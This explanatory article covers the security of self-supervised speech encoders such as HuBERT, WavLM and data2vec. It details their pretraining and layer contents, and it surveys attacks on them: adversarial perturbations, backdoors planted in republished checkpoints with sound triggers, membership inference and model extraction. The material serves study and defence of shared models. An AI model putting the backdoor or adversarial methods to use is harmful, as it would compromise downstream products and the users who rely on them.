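# The Security of Self-Supervised Speech Encoders such as HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec

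## Pretrained speech encoders and the kinds of attack on them

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns a recording of speech into a sequence of feature vectors, lists of numbers that other software can use to determine what someone said, who said it, or whether the voice is synthetic. HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec are three encoders that anyone can download. Their developers trained them on large collections of recordings without transcripts or other labels, a method called self-supervised pretraining, and published the weights, the millions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Other developers use the file of weights, called a checkpoint, to build downstream systems for particular tasks, such as dictation or unlocking an account by voice.

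The same encoder file can therefore be used in many products from unrelated developers. The central question about the security of these encoders is which flaws systems share when they use the same one.

### From one second of sound to an answer

HuBERT takes audio at 16,000 samples a second. The first part of the network is a stack of seven convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the waveform. The first layer moves five samples at a time and each of the other six moves two steps at a time, so together they shorten the sequence by a factor of 5 × 2⁶ = 320 (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, *HuBERT*, 2021). This gives one vector every 20 milliseconds, or about 50 a second. A single second of audio gives exactly 49, because each vector covers a window of 400 samples (25 milliseconds) and the samples left over at the end do not fill another window. HuBERT's convolutional layers come from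 an earlier Facebook AI encoder, wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, *wav2vec 2.0*, 2020).

At this stage each vector depends only on its own 25 milliseconds of sound. The second part of the network is a Transformer, a stack of layers in which the vector at each position can depend on the vectors at all the others. The smaller "base" versions of both encoders have 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector; the "large" versions have 24 layers and 1,024 numbers. Every layer produces a set of 49 vectors, and a developer can use one layer's set or a mixture of several. A single layer of a base model puts out 49 × 768 = 37,632 numbers for a second of sound, more than twice as many as went in, so the encoder does not compress the sound. It arranges the information so that a very simple program can use it.

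How simple the downstream model can be depends on the task. For transcription, Hsu and colleagues add one output layer that scores 29 symbols (the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank") at each position. The simplest decoding method takes the best symbol at each of the 49 positions, merges repeats and drops the blanks, so that "nn–oo–t" becomes "not". For a label for a whole recording, such as an emotion or a keyword, the downstream model can average the vectors over time and pass the average through a single linear layer. *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) used downstream models of this kind, which are tiny compared with the encoder.

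### Why developers download an encoder, and what they change

Pretraining takes a lot of computing power. Baevski and colleagues trained their base model on 64 GPUs for 1.6 days, and their large model, on 53,200 hours of audiobook recordings, on 128 GPUs for 5.2 days. Hsu and colleagues used 256 GPUs to pretrain the largest HuBERT, but eight to adapt any of their models to transcription. Adaptation can also work with few labels. Baevski and colleagues adapted a pretrained model with as little as ten minutes of transcribed speech, or 48 recordings. A small company that wants a recogniser for its own field therefore has little reason to pretrain its own model.

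Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) point out in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* that an attacker can also download a pretrained checkpoint, alter it and upload the altered version to a public repository. A developer who downloads that copy may then build it into an application such as access control.

A developer who uses a frozen encoder leaves its weights unchanged and trains only the new parts on top. Those parts may take the output of the encoder's last layer alone, or a weighted sum of all the layers, with the weighting learned separately for each task. Fine-tuning means further training on labelled data that also changes the encoder's own weights, though seldom all of them. Baevski and colleagues trained only the new output layer for the first 10,000 updates, then the Transformer as well. They never updated the convolutional layers, and neither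 did Hsu and colleagues. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), a study of speech language models, froze the bottom 9 of an encoder's 24 layers and updated the top 15. A fine-tuned product can therefore still contain a large block of weights identical to the public ones, and an attacker who identifies the checkpoint knows those weights exactly.

Papers use the term "fine-tuning" in different ways. Yun and colleagues also apply it to training a downstream model on the encoder's outputs. A claim that a flaw "survives fine-tuning" is much weaker if the encoder's weights were never updated.

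### Measuring errors and noise

The usual measure for transcription is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "do not open the front door" and the recogniser outputs "do now open front door please", it has substituted "now" for "not", deleted "the" and inserted "please". That is three errors over six words, a WER of 50%. The WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on insertions. It also does not account for meaning. The output "do open the front door" reverses the instruction, but its single deletion gives a WER of only 17%. For attacks that aim at a particular sentence, how often the attacker gets that sentence is a more informative measure.

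A speaker verification system decides whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. It computes a similarity score between the new recording and a stored one and accepts the speaker if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold admits more impostors (false acceptance), while raising it rejects more genuine users (false rejection). The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal. For example, if 1,000 impostor attempts and 1,000 genuine attempts produce 30 errors each at some threshold, the equal error rate is 3%. Random guessing gives 50%. A deployed system uses a threshold fixed in advance, so an equal error rate recomputed on attacked recordings, which may use a different threshold, can understate the harm.

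Researchers also need to say how much sound an attacker added. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the added sound, in decibels: 10 × log₁₀(speech power ÷ added power). At 10 dB, the added sound has a tenth of the speech's power and about a third of its amplitude (the height of the waveform). At 30 dB, it has a thousandth of the power and about a thirtieth of the amplitude. A high SNR suggests that listeners will miss the added sound but doesn't guarantee it, because audibility also depends on the sound's frequencies. *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Feng, Hebbar and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that shape the noise to fall at frequencies where the speech is loud enough to mask it.

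### What the attacker can see

Security papers sort attackers by what they know. Feng and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who sees the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. With gradients, the attacker can work out which direction to change each of those 16,000 input numbers to move the output most. A black-box attacker can only observe the model's answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also requires knowledge of the training data for white-box access, and calls everything between white-box and black-box "gray-box".

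A shared encoder makes that middle ground the normal case. A product's downstream model may be closed and run on a company's server, while its encoder is a public file that the attacker can inspect. Wu and colleagues call an attacker "limited-knowledge" if they have the encoder but don't know the task or anything else downstream, and "zero-knowledge" if they lack even the encoder and work on a surrogate, a different model that stands in for it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), which is about encoders in general, also assumes an attacker with full access to the public encoder and little knowledge of the tasks. It includes the case where the developer has since fine-tuned the encoder and added defences.

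### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker touches | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The input, while the system is in use | The target's weights, or queries to it, or a related public model |
| Backdoor | The weights or the training data beforehand, then the input | A way to alter either one, and later a way to get the trigger into the input |
| Membership inference | Nothing; the attacker studies the outputs for traces of the training data | Queries; weights can help |
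| Model extraction | Nothing; the attacker collects outputs to train a copy | Queries |

An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Let x be the clean recording, y the correct answer, δ the added sound, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer departs from a given one. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any mistake and looks for the δ that maximizes L(x + δ, y) while keeping the size of δ below a limit ε. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer ŷ in advance and minimizes L(x + δ, ŷ) under the same limit. An attacker who has the model's weights follows the gradient of the loss to find δ. Without the weights, the attacker can use many queries to estimate how to change δ, or build the example on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

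To use either formula, the attacker must know what a right or wrong answer looks like. An attacker who has only the encoder does not know whether the product transcribes speech or identifies speakers, and so has no y to put in. Wu and colleagues instead push the encoder's feature vectors as far as they can from those of the clean recording, which requires no y.

A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input pattern, the trigger, appears. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) describes the classic way to plant one. The attacker adds the trigger to part of the training data, and the model learns to associate it with an output the attacker chose. The model still handles ordinary inputs as before, so the tests a developer would normally run don't reveal the backdoor. The other way is to alter the weights directly, as in the republished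 checkpoint. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control both during training and during use. In the scenario of Yun and colleagues, control during use is easy, since the attacker only has to play a sound, such as a barking dog, near the microphone. Control during training is harder to judge. Their attacker publishes the altered copy and waits, and whether a developer would choose it over the original depends on repositories and habits, which can't be studied by experimenting on the network.

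An attacker who plants a backdoor in an encoder cannot know the labels of downstream systems that nobody has built yet, so they cannot aim for a specific result such as "accept this speaker as the manager". Yun and colleagues conclude that the realistic aim is an untargeted attack, in which the trigger makes the encoder's features useless to any downstream system.

**Membership inference** is working out whether a given recording, or any recording of a given speaker, was in a model's training data. In one of the most efficient and widely used versions, described by Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss on an example is unusually low, because training lowers the loss on the training examples. This is harder to do with speech encoders, because the pretraining loss depends on parts of the network that downstream users don't need and that, according to Yun and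 colleagues, developers often keep private. Without those parts, the attacker has to look for traces of membership in the feature vectors. The harm from a successful attack depends on the training data. HuBERT's training recordings come from LibriVox, a public collection of audiobooks read by volunteers, so anyone can already find out who is in it. If an encoder were trained on calls to a clinic, membership alone could reveal that someone was a patient.

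In **model extraction**, the attacker sends many inputs to a model, records the outputs and trains a copy on the pairs. Vassilev and colleagues also count recovering a model's architecture or weights as extraction, though they cite work showing that exact recovery is impossible, so the attacker ends up with a different network that performs about as well. HuBERT is free, so attackers don't need to extract it. They target encoders behind a paid interface and private models built from public ones. Extraction may be only a first step, since the attacker can use a good copy as a surrogate, computing gradients on it to make adversarial examples against the original.

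### Why sharing an encoder might or might not mean sharing its flaws

A downstream system built on a frozen encoder gets information about the sound only from the encoder's vectors. If two recordings produce identical vectors in every layer the system uses, it cannot tell them apart, whatever its task or training. A backdoor that maps all triggered speech to a single vector would make triggered recordings nearly indistinguishable to every such system.

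Most flaws in an encoder affect some downstream systems more than others. An adversarial perturbation shifts the encoder's vectors without erasing the information in them, and a shift that ruins a transcription may have little effect on speaker verification. Products may also weight the encoder's layers differently, so damage to one layer can matter much more in one product than in another. Fine-tuning changes the weights the attacker studied, by an amount that depends on how long the developer trains and how many layers stay frozen. Two encoders with the same design but separate pretraining, such as the large versions of HuBERT and WavLM, which both use 24-layer Transformers, need not share any weights. A flaw can therefore carry over from one to the other only if both happened to learn similar features.

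## How HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec learn from unlabelled speech

An encoder's features depend on its pretraining task, so two encoders that share no weights may still learn similar features if their tasks were similar. HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec all learn by masked prediction. The training software hides stretches of a recording, the network predicts something about them from the surrounding sound, and the software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The correct answers come from the recordings themselves.

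The encoders differ in what the network predicts. HuBERT predicts a number that a clustering program assigned to each 20-millisecond frame of sound. WavLM predicts the same kind of number, but its recordings sometimes have a second voice or background noise mixed in. In data2vec, the network predicts a vector that a second copy of the network computes from the full recording. All three take most of their design from wav2vec 2.0, which was trained to pick the true content of a hidden frame out of 101 candidates.

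### The shared network and how training hides sound

The networks have nearly the same architecture. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) calls the differences very minor and argues that the training objectives lead separate models to overlapping features. Each of the seven convolutional layers outputs 512 numbers at every position. A Transformer by itself does not register the order of its inputs, so wav2vec 2.0 and its successors have one more convolution that adds information about where each frame is relative to its neighbours. In wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, this convolution is 128 positions (about 2.6 seconds) wide.

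Masking happens between the two parts of the network. The convolutional layers process the whole recording, and then training replaces some of their output vectors with one learned vector that carries no information about the sound. In the main wav2vec 2.0 models, each frame has a 6.5% chance of starting a masked span. Each span covers ten frames, or 200 milliseconds, and spans may overlap. A frame stays visible only if neither it nor any of the nine frames before it starts a span. This has a probability of 0.935¹⁰ ≈ 0.51, so training hides about 49% of the frames. Because spans overlap, the average hidden stretch in a 15-second recording lasts 299 milliseconds, and the longest can reach two seconds. The base version of data2vec uses the same settings. HuBERT raises the chance of starting a span to 8%, which by the same calculation hides about 57% of the frames.

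The hidden stretches have to be long because neighbouring frames sound alike. When Baevski and colleagues masked single frames, the prediction task became trivial and the features were poor for transcription. They tested span length in an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one part of a method to see how much it matters. The average WER was 7.97% with ten-frame spans, 8.33% with eight-frame spans and 8.43% with fifteen-frame spans. Preventing the ten-frame spans from overlapping, while hiding the same share of frames, raised the WER to 9.15%. Non-overlapping spans of random length, drawn from a Poisson distribution with an average of 15, gave 8.13%. Much of the benefit of overlapping spans therefore seems to come from the varied lengths they produce.

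Because the network learns to use the surrounding sound, an attacker who adds sound to one part of a recording can also change the features of frames that don't contain the added sound.

### wav2vec 2.0: one true frame among 101 candidates

In wav2vec 2.0, the target for a masked frame comes from a quantiser, a module that replaces a vector with one of a limited set of codes. The quantiser receives the frame's convolutional output before masking. It picks one entry from each of two codebooks of 320 vectors and joins the two, which allows 320² = 102,400 combinations. The network learns the codebooks during pretraining, together with its other parameters.

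The Transformer receives the masked sequence and puts out a vector cₜ at hidden position t. Let qₜ be the true code for that position. The training software mixes qₜ with 100 distractors, which are codes taken from other hidden frames of the same recording, and computes a contrastive loss:

Lₘ = −log [ exp(sim(cₜ, qₜ)/κ) ÷ Σ exp(sim(cₜ, q̃)/κ) ]

The sum runs over all 101 candidates q̃, and the constant κ is 0.1. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If the network scores all candidates equally, each has a probability of 1/101 and the loss is log 101 ≈ 4.6. The loss falls towards zero as cₜ moves closer to the true code and away from the distractors.

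This loss, L_m, doesn't ensure that the quantiser uses all of its codes, so Baevski and colleagues add a diversity loss, L_d, which is lowest when the quantiser uses all 320 entries of each codebook equally often. The total loss is L_m + 0.1 × L_d.

Their main ablation asked whether the codes are necessary. They pretrained the base model on 960 hours of audiobooks, fine-tuned it on ten hours of transcribed speech, and compared coded targets with unrounded ("continuous") vectors:

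| Input to the Transformer | Target | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Coded | 7.97% |
| Continuous | Continuous | 8.58% |
| Coded | Continuous | 11.18% |
| Coded | Coded | 12.18% |

Coding the input throws away information that the Transformer needs, but coding the target helps. With continuous targets, the network picked the right candidate more often during training (78% of the time, against 62% with coded targets), yet its features were worse for transcription. Baevski and colleagues suggest that a continuous target contains traces of the speaker and the background. The network can use these to pick the right candidate without learning much about speech, so a better score on the pretraining task does not guarantee better features.

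### HuBERT: predicting cluster numbers

HuBERT makes its training targets in a separate step from training the network. Hsu and colleagues first describe each frame with 39 standard acoustic measurements (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs), which summarise how the sound's energy is spread over frequencies and how that spread is changing. They then group the frames with k-means, a clustering method that starts with 100 centre points, assigns each frame to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its frames, and repeats the last two steps. Each frame's final cluster number is its target, and the network trains for 250,000 steps to predict the targets of the hidden frames.

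These first labels are crude, but the network trained on them produces better features than the 39 measurements. Hsu and colleagues therefore run k-means again, with 500 clusters, on the output of the network's sixth Transformer layer and train for another 400,000 steps on the new labels. To save memory, they compute the 500 cluster centres from a random tenth of the recordings. The two rounds produce the base model and take about 62 hours at the reported speed of 9.5 hours per 100,000 steps on 32 GPUs. For the larger versions, they cluster the output of the finished base model's ninth layer and train once on those labels.

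To turn the network's output into a prediction, a learned matrix A maps the output vector oₜ to a shorter vector. The software compares this with a learned vector e_c for each cluster c. A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(sim(A·oₜ, e_c)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(sim(A·oₜ, e_c′)/τ), with τ = 0.1

The sum runs over all clusters c′. The loss is the total of −log p(zₜ) over the hidden frames, where zₜ is the cluster number that k-means assigned to frame t.

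Suppose there are only three clusters and the first is correct. Their similarities for one hidden frame are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Dividing by 0.1 gives 9, 6 and 5. The exponentials are about 8,103, 403 and 148, which add up to 8,655. The probability of the correct cluster is 8,103 ÷ 8,655 ≈ 0.94, and the loss is −log 0.94 ≈ 0.07. If the second cluster had been correct, its probability would have been 0.05 and the loss about 3.1, so training would have pushed A·oₜ strongly towards e₂.

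The temperature τ is needed because cosine similarity never exceeds 1. With 500 clusters and without dividing by τ = 0.1, even a similarity of 1 with the right cluster and −1 with the other 499 would give the right cluster a probability of only 1.5%.

Published versions of this loss can mislead readers who want to implement it. Hsu and colleagues omit the minus sign before the sum of log p, as do Yun and colleagues, whose formula minimises the sum. Minimising it would train the network to give the correct cluster as little probability as possible. The WavLM paper includes the minus sign. The vectors e_c are separate weights that the network learns, but Yun and colleagues describe e_c as the centre of cluster c. That can't be right for the base model, where A·oₜ and e_c have 256 numbers each, while the k-means centres have 39 in the first round and 768 in the second.

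In the main HuBERT ablation, Hsu and colleagues pretrained base models for 100,000 steps with the loss computed on only the hidden frames, all frames, or only the visible frames. They fine-tuned each model on ten hours of speech and repeated the comparison with labels of different quality. The second column of the table gives the share of uncertainty about the actual speech sound that knowing the cluster number removes.

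| Source of the labels | Uncertainty removed | WER, hidden frames | WER, all frames | WER, visible frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clusters of acoustic measurements | 24% | 17.86% | 29.57% | 96.37% |
| 500 clusters, sixth layer of first-round model | 64% | 11.91% | 13.47% | 23.29% |
| 500 clusters, ninth layer of second-round model | 70% | 10.75% | 11.59% | 13.79% |
| A recogniser trained on transcripts | 81% | 10.38% | 9.16% | 9.79% |

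With poor labels, whether pretraining works at all depends on which frames the loss covers. For a visible frame, the network can work out the cluster number from the frame itself, so it learns to imitate k-means, mistakes included. For a hidden frame, it has to use the surrounding speech, and errors in the labels do much less damage. Hsu and colleagues argue that consistent labels matter more than correct ones. The last row fits this explanation, since the loss on visible frames helps when the labels are good enough to be worth imitating. Having more clusters doesn't explain the better results in the second and third rows, because with the acoustic measurements, 500 clusters gave 18.40%, slightly worse than 100 clusters did.

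### WavLM: HuBERT's task with other voices mixed in

In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept HuBERT's loss but changed the input, the position encoding and the training data. They changed the input because HuBERT had been trained on speech with only one speaker at a time. A system they built on HuBERT to separate overlapping voices did hardly better than one without a pretrained encoder.

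WavLM's pretraining alters 20% of the recordings by adding a piece of another recording from the same training batch at a random place. The added voice is between 5 decibels quieter and 5 decibels louder than the main voice; at its loudest, it has about three times the main voice's power. It never covers more than half of the recording, so only the main speaker is present throughout. The labels still come from the original recording, and the network has to identify the main voice and follow it to predict them. In the Base+ and Large versions, one in ten of the additions is background noise instead, between 20 decibels quieter and 5 decibels louder than the speech.

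WavLM's pretraining teaches it to disregard randomly chosen recordings added to its input. An adversarial perturbation is also an added sound, but an attacker looks for the waveform that changes the features most, and WavLM's loss doesn't cover that case. The other three encoders' losses have no term for keeping features steady when someone adds a sound.

The second change concerns attention, the calculation that sets how much each frame in a Transformer layer draws on every other frame. The layer computes a match score for each pair of frames, and WavLM adds a number that depends on the distance between them. The layer adjusts this number according to the content of the frame that is drawing on the other, because the same distance can matter differently during silence and during a word. Every distance under 80 frames (1.6 seconds) has its own learned number in each direction, longer distances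 share numbers in groups, and all distances of 800 frames (16 seconds) or more share one. This adds only about 20,000 parameters to a model of 94.7 million.

Chen and colleagues trained WavLM Base+ and Large on 94,000 hours of audio: 60,000 hours of audiobooks, 24,000 hours of English speech from the European Parliament, and 10,000 hours from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts, YouTube videos and audiobooks. They trained the plain Base version on the same 960 hours as HuBERT's base model.

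They tested the changes on SUPERB, a benchmark of fifteen speech tasks, with the encoder frozen:

| Model | Diarization error | Phoneme error | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base | 5.88% | 5.41% | 6.42% |
| WavLM Base | 4.55% | 4.84% | 6.21% |
| WavLM Base without the mixing | 6.03% | 4.85% | 6.08% |
| WavLM Base with the old position encoding | 4.72% | 5.22% | 6.80% |

WavLM is better than HuBERT at diarization (working out who spoke when) because of the mixing. Without it, WavLM's error is slightly higher than HuBERT's. Transcription is marginally better without the mixing, while the new position encoding helps with recognising both phonemes and words. Most of these differences don't show in the average score over all the tasks, which is between 71.7 and 72.0 for all three WavLM variants.

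The evidence for the third change is weaker. Base+ is the same size as Base but performs better, with speaker identification accuracy rising from 84.5% to 89.4%, and Chen and colleagues credit its larger and more varied training data. But Base+ also trained for more than twice as many steps, on better labels, and with noise among the sounds mixed into its training audio, and they did not test the effect of the data separately.

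The source of those labels is also relevant to whether the models share flaws. For WavLM Base+ and Large, Chen and colleagues clustered the ninth-layer features of the released second-round HuBERT base model instead of starting again from acoustic measurements. Hsu and colleagues had used the same layer of the same model for HuBERT Large. HuBERT Large and WavLM Large were therefore trained to predict clusters of the same network's features, though neither contains that network's weights. Chen and colleagues also tried second-round labels from WavLM's own first round, but HuBERT's labels worked slightly better, lowering WER by 0.2 points on one test set.

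### data2vec: matching a slower copy of itself

data2vec has no clusters and no codes. Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *data2vec*, wanted a single training method for speech, images and text, and text is the only one of the three that usually comes divided into ready-made units. Their answer was to let the network supply its own targets.

Training keeps two copies of the network. The student receives the masked recording, and the teacher receives the full one. At each hidden position, the student tries to reproduce what the teacher computed there. The teacher doesn't learn from its own errors. After each training step, its weights Δ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

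Δ ← τΔ + (1 − τ)θ

This τ, a different constant from HuBERT's temperature, rises from 0.999 to 0.9999 over the first 30,000 steps and then stays there. The contribution of old weights to the teacher halves in about 700 steps at 0.999 and about 6,900 at 0.9999. The teacher therefore changes quickly while the network is still nearly random, and more slowly once the weights are worth preserving. The teacher and student share their convolutional layers and position encoding.

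data2vec normalises the output of each of the teacher's top eight layers across the recording, then averages them to get the target yₜ = (1/8) Σ âₜˡ, where âₜˡ is the normalised output of layer l at position t. For speech, the loss is the squared difference between the student's prediction and yₜ at the hidden positions. The teacher's Transformer attends to the complete recording, so yₜ contains information from all of it. Unlike a HuBERT label, which comes from a fixed list of 500, yₜ can differ for every occurrence of the same sound.

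A network that makes its own training targets can reach zero loss without learning anything if the student and teacher output the same vector for every frame. Baevski and colleagues call this collapse and found it more likely with speech than with images or text, because neighbouring speech frames are so similar. It also tends to happen when the learning rate is too high or when the teacher's weights follow the student's too closely. Normalising the targets over the recording helps prevent collapse by forcing them to vary over time.

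Baevski and colleagues also tested different training targets. Averaging several of the teacher's layers worked better than using the top layer alone, and the difference was large for speech. Transcription was most accurate when the teacher processed the whole recording rather than only a window around each frame. Each Transformer layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. Targets from the feed-forward step gave a WER of 13.1%, while targets from the attention step gave 100%, which made the model unusable. Baevski and colleagues think the attention output contains too much about other frames and too little about the frame in question.

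data2vec's success with continuous targets seems to contradict the wav2vec 2.0 ablation, in which continuous targets were worse than coded ones. But the targets in the two experiments were different. wav2vec 2.0's continuous targets came from the convolutional layers, where each vector covers 25 milliseconds of sound, details of the recording included. data2vec's come from the upper layers of a Transformer that has seen the whole recording, and the student has to reproduce them instead of telling them apart from distractors. The earlier result therefore holds for targets taken close to the waveform. Baevski and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, that a network doesn't need to learn discrete units if its targets carry enough context.

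### How much the objective matters for accuracy

The data2vec paper compares the four encoders on the harder half of the LibriSpeech audiobook test set. All the recognisers use the same kind of simple language model, which scores word sequences by how often they occur in text. The error rates below are for encoders fine-tuned on 1 hour and on 100 hours of transcribed speech.

| Encoder | Unlabelled audio, base / large | Parameters, base / large | WER of base, 1 h / 100 h | WER of large, 1 h / 100 h |
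|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 960 h / 53,200 h | 95M / 317M | 11.3% / 8.0% | 7.1% / 4.6% |
| HuBERT | 960 h / 60,000 h | 95M / 317M | 11.3% / 8.1% | 6.8% / 4.5% |
| WavLM | 960 h / 94,000 h | 95M / 317M | 10.8% / 7.7% | 6.6% / 4.6% |
| data2vec | 960 h / 60,000 h | about 90M / 300M | 9.1% / 6.8% | 6.3% / 4.6% |

The base models are the fairer comparison because all four learned from the same 960 hours, and among them data2vec is clearly ahead. With large models and 100 hours of labels, the four error rates are within 0.1 points of each other. A developer using that setup has almost no reason to prefer one encoder based on transcription accuracy, and could choose on other grounds, including security. HuBERT also has an "extra-large" version with 48 layers and 964 million parameters. After fine-tuning on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech, and with a stronger language model, its error rate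 on this test was 2.9%, compared with 3.3% for the large version.

The language model accounts for a good part of these figures, especially when transcribed speech is scarce. Baevski and colleagues fine-tuned the large wav2vec 2.0 on ten minutes of speech and tested it on the easier half of the test set. Its WER was 40.2% without a language model, 6.6% with the simple language model, and 4.8% with a Transformer language model. The language model resolves many words that the encoder's output leaves uncertain. Two products with the same encoder but different language models may therefore react differently to the same disturbance.

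### What developers publish and what they leave out

All four research groups released code and pretrained weights, and HuBERT's developers also released fine-tuned models. The papers give the masking settings, learning rates and numbers of training steps, and the training recordings come from public collections. Someone with enough GPUs could repeat the pretraining but would get a model with different weights.

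For HuBERT and WavLM, the two parts that Yun and colleagues describe as often private are the projection matrix A and the codebook of vectors e_c. Checkpoints from different sources may differ in whether they include these parts, so anyone who needs them has to check the specific file. Without them, nobody can run the loss-based membership test, and an attacker planting a backdoor can't simply continue the original training to keep the encoder working normally on clean speech.

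The k-means centres, a third part separate from the codebook, are needed to give new recordings the labels on which HuBERT trained. Anyone with the encoder can make a substitute by running k-means on its features, which is how Chen and colleagues got WavLM's labels from the released HuBERT. The substitute should be about as good as the original. When Hsu and colleagues repeated the clustering ten times with 500 clusters on the first-round model's sixth layer, the share of uncertainty removed averaged 68.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With new labels, an attacker could freeze the encoder and train a new A and a new set of vectors e_c on top, so keeping the codebook private makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. The rebuilt parts are less useful for membership inference because they never trained on the original recordings, and any trace of those recordings would have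 to come from the encoder alone.

Computing wav2vec 2.0's loss requires its quantiser, including the two codebooks, while data2vec has no codebook but requires the teacher's weights. By the end of training, the student's weights are probably a close substitute for the teacher's, because the base model's learning rate shrinks towards zero over the last 28,000 of 400,000 steps, which gives the teacher's weights time to approach the student's.

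## What the encoder layers carry and how many systems depend on them

A checkpoint holds every layer of the network, and different layers suit different tasks. Lower layers tend to be better for telling voices apart, and upper layers for telling words apart. This is one reason damage to a single layer can affect two products differently.

### Measuring what a layer carries

Researchers usually test what a layer carries with a probe, a small classifier trained on that layer's vectors while the encoder stays unchanged. If the probe can identify the phoneme (a basic speech sound, such as the "k" in "cat") in each frame, the layer carries that information in a form that is easy to extract. The result also depends on the probe, since a bigger one may extract information that a smaller one misses.

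Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, wanted to avoid that dependence. They studied wav2vec 2.0 largely with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which measures how closely two sets of paired vectors are related. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, then applied CCA to eleven encoders. To measure phoneme information, they took x to be a layer's output averaged over the middle third of a phoneme, and y to be a list of 39 numbers with a 1 for the phoneme in question and 0 everywhere else. CCA finds the weightings v and w for which the two weighted sums correlate most strongly:

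(v₁, w₁) = argmax corr(vᵀx, wᵀy)

The calculation then finds the next-best pair of sums that don't correlate with the earlier ones, and repeats this for up to 39 pairs. The score is a weighted average of the correlations and can't exceed 1. Because x has 768 numbers, correlations can easily arise by chance, so Pasad and colleagues fitted the weightings on 80% of about 7,000 segments and computed the score on a held-out 10%. They also ran an untrained network with random weights. Its vectors changed little from layer to layer, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the patterns in the trained models.

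A high canonical correlation analysis (CCA) score doesn't guarantee that a simple downstream model can use the information. wav2vec 2.0 Base and WavLM Base have similar CCA scores for word identity, but WavLM Base matched words much better when Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, averaged each word's frames and compared the averages directly.

### Phonemes and words

In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) trained linear probes on the released base versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The table gives the share of frames in which the probe correctly identified the phoneme. Always guessing the most common phoneme would score 11.6%.

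| Layer | HuBERT Base | wav2vec 2.0 Base |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 46% | 51% |
| Transformer layer 1 | 70% | 72% |
| Layer 5 | 82% | 83% |
| Layer 9 | 86% | 85% |
| Layer 10 | 87% | 84% |
| Layer 11 | 87% | 74% |
| Layer 12 | 87% | 74% |

The two encoders are almost equal up to layer 10, and then wav2vec 2.0 loses ten points. It is trained to identify a frame's own convolutional content, and Pasad and colleagues found that its upper layers become more like the input again, as if they were reconstructing it. When they masked parts of the recording, as in pretraining, and measured only the masked segments, the last two layers carried more phoneme and word information than they did without masking. Downstream systems normally receive unmasked speech, so a developer who uses only the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 is using one of its poorer layers.

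Word information peaks at layers 9 and 10 in HuBERT and 7 and 8 in wav2vec 2.0, where a linear probe identifies the word from a single frame somewhat more than 90% of the time. Each frame carries information about its word from beyond the adjacent sounds. Huo and Dunbar tested for this because a few phonemes are often enough to identify a word, so good phoneme information alone could explain the probe's accuracy. They subtracted the estimated average vector for each phoneme from the frames, then did the same with triphones (a phoneme together with both its neighbours). Removing the triphone information substantially reduced accuracy in the peak layers for words of three to six phonemes, but accuracy stayed well above what guessing the most likely word would achieve.

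data2vec has two peaks, according to Pasad. The first is at the lowest layer included in the training target, which is layer 5 of 12 in the base model because the target averages the top eight. The second is near the top of the network. Word information peaks a couple of layers above phoneme information.

The layers that carry a given kind of information differ between model sizes. In the large wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 60,000 hours of speech, Pasad and colleagues found phoneme information strongest at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19, with a dip between. Word identity was strongest from layer 12 to 18. Layers 14 to 16 were the most similar to GloVe vectors, which represent word meanings learned from text.

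### Voices and pitch

Pitch in hertz is easiest to read from the lowest layers. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) pretrained a HuBERT and a wav2vec 2.0, then trained probes to estimate pitch in hertz from each layer. At layer 1, the probes accounted for 89% of the variation in pitch in HuBERT and 92% in wav2vec 2.0. For HuBERT, the figure fell to about 69% at layer 8. But whether pitch was high or low for a given speaker was about equally easy to read from all twelve layers.

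In several models, the lower and middle layers are the most useful for recognizing speakers. *INSPIRE* (2026), a benchmark for finding recordings that fit an instruction, reports that speaker search with HuBERT Large and WavLM Large works best from the lower to middle layers. In *TS-SUPERB* (2025), speaker verification systems built on WavLM Base+ learned to rely more on the bottom layers, while transcription systems relied most on layer 10.

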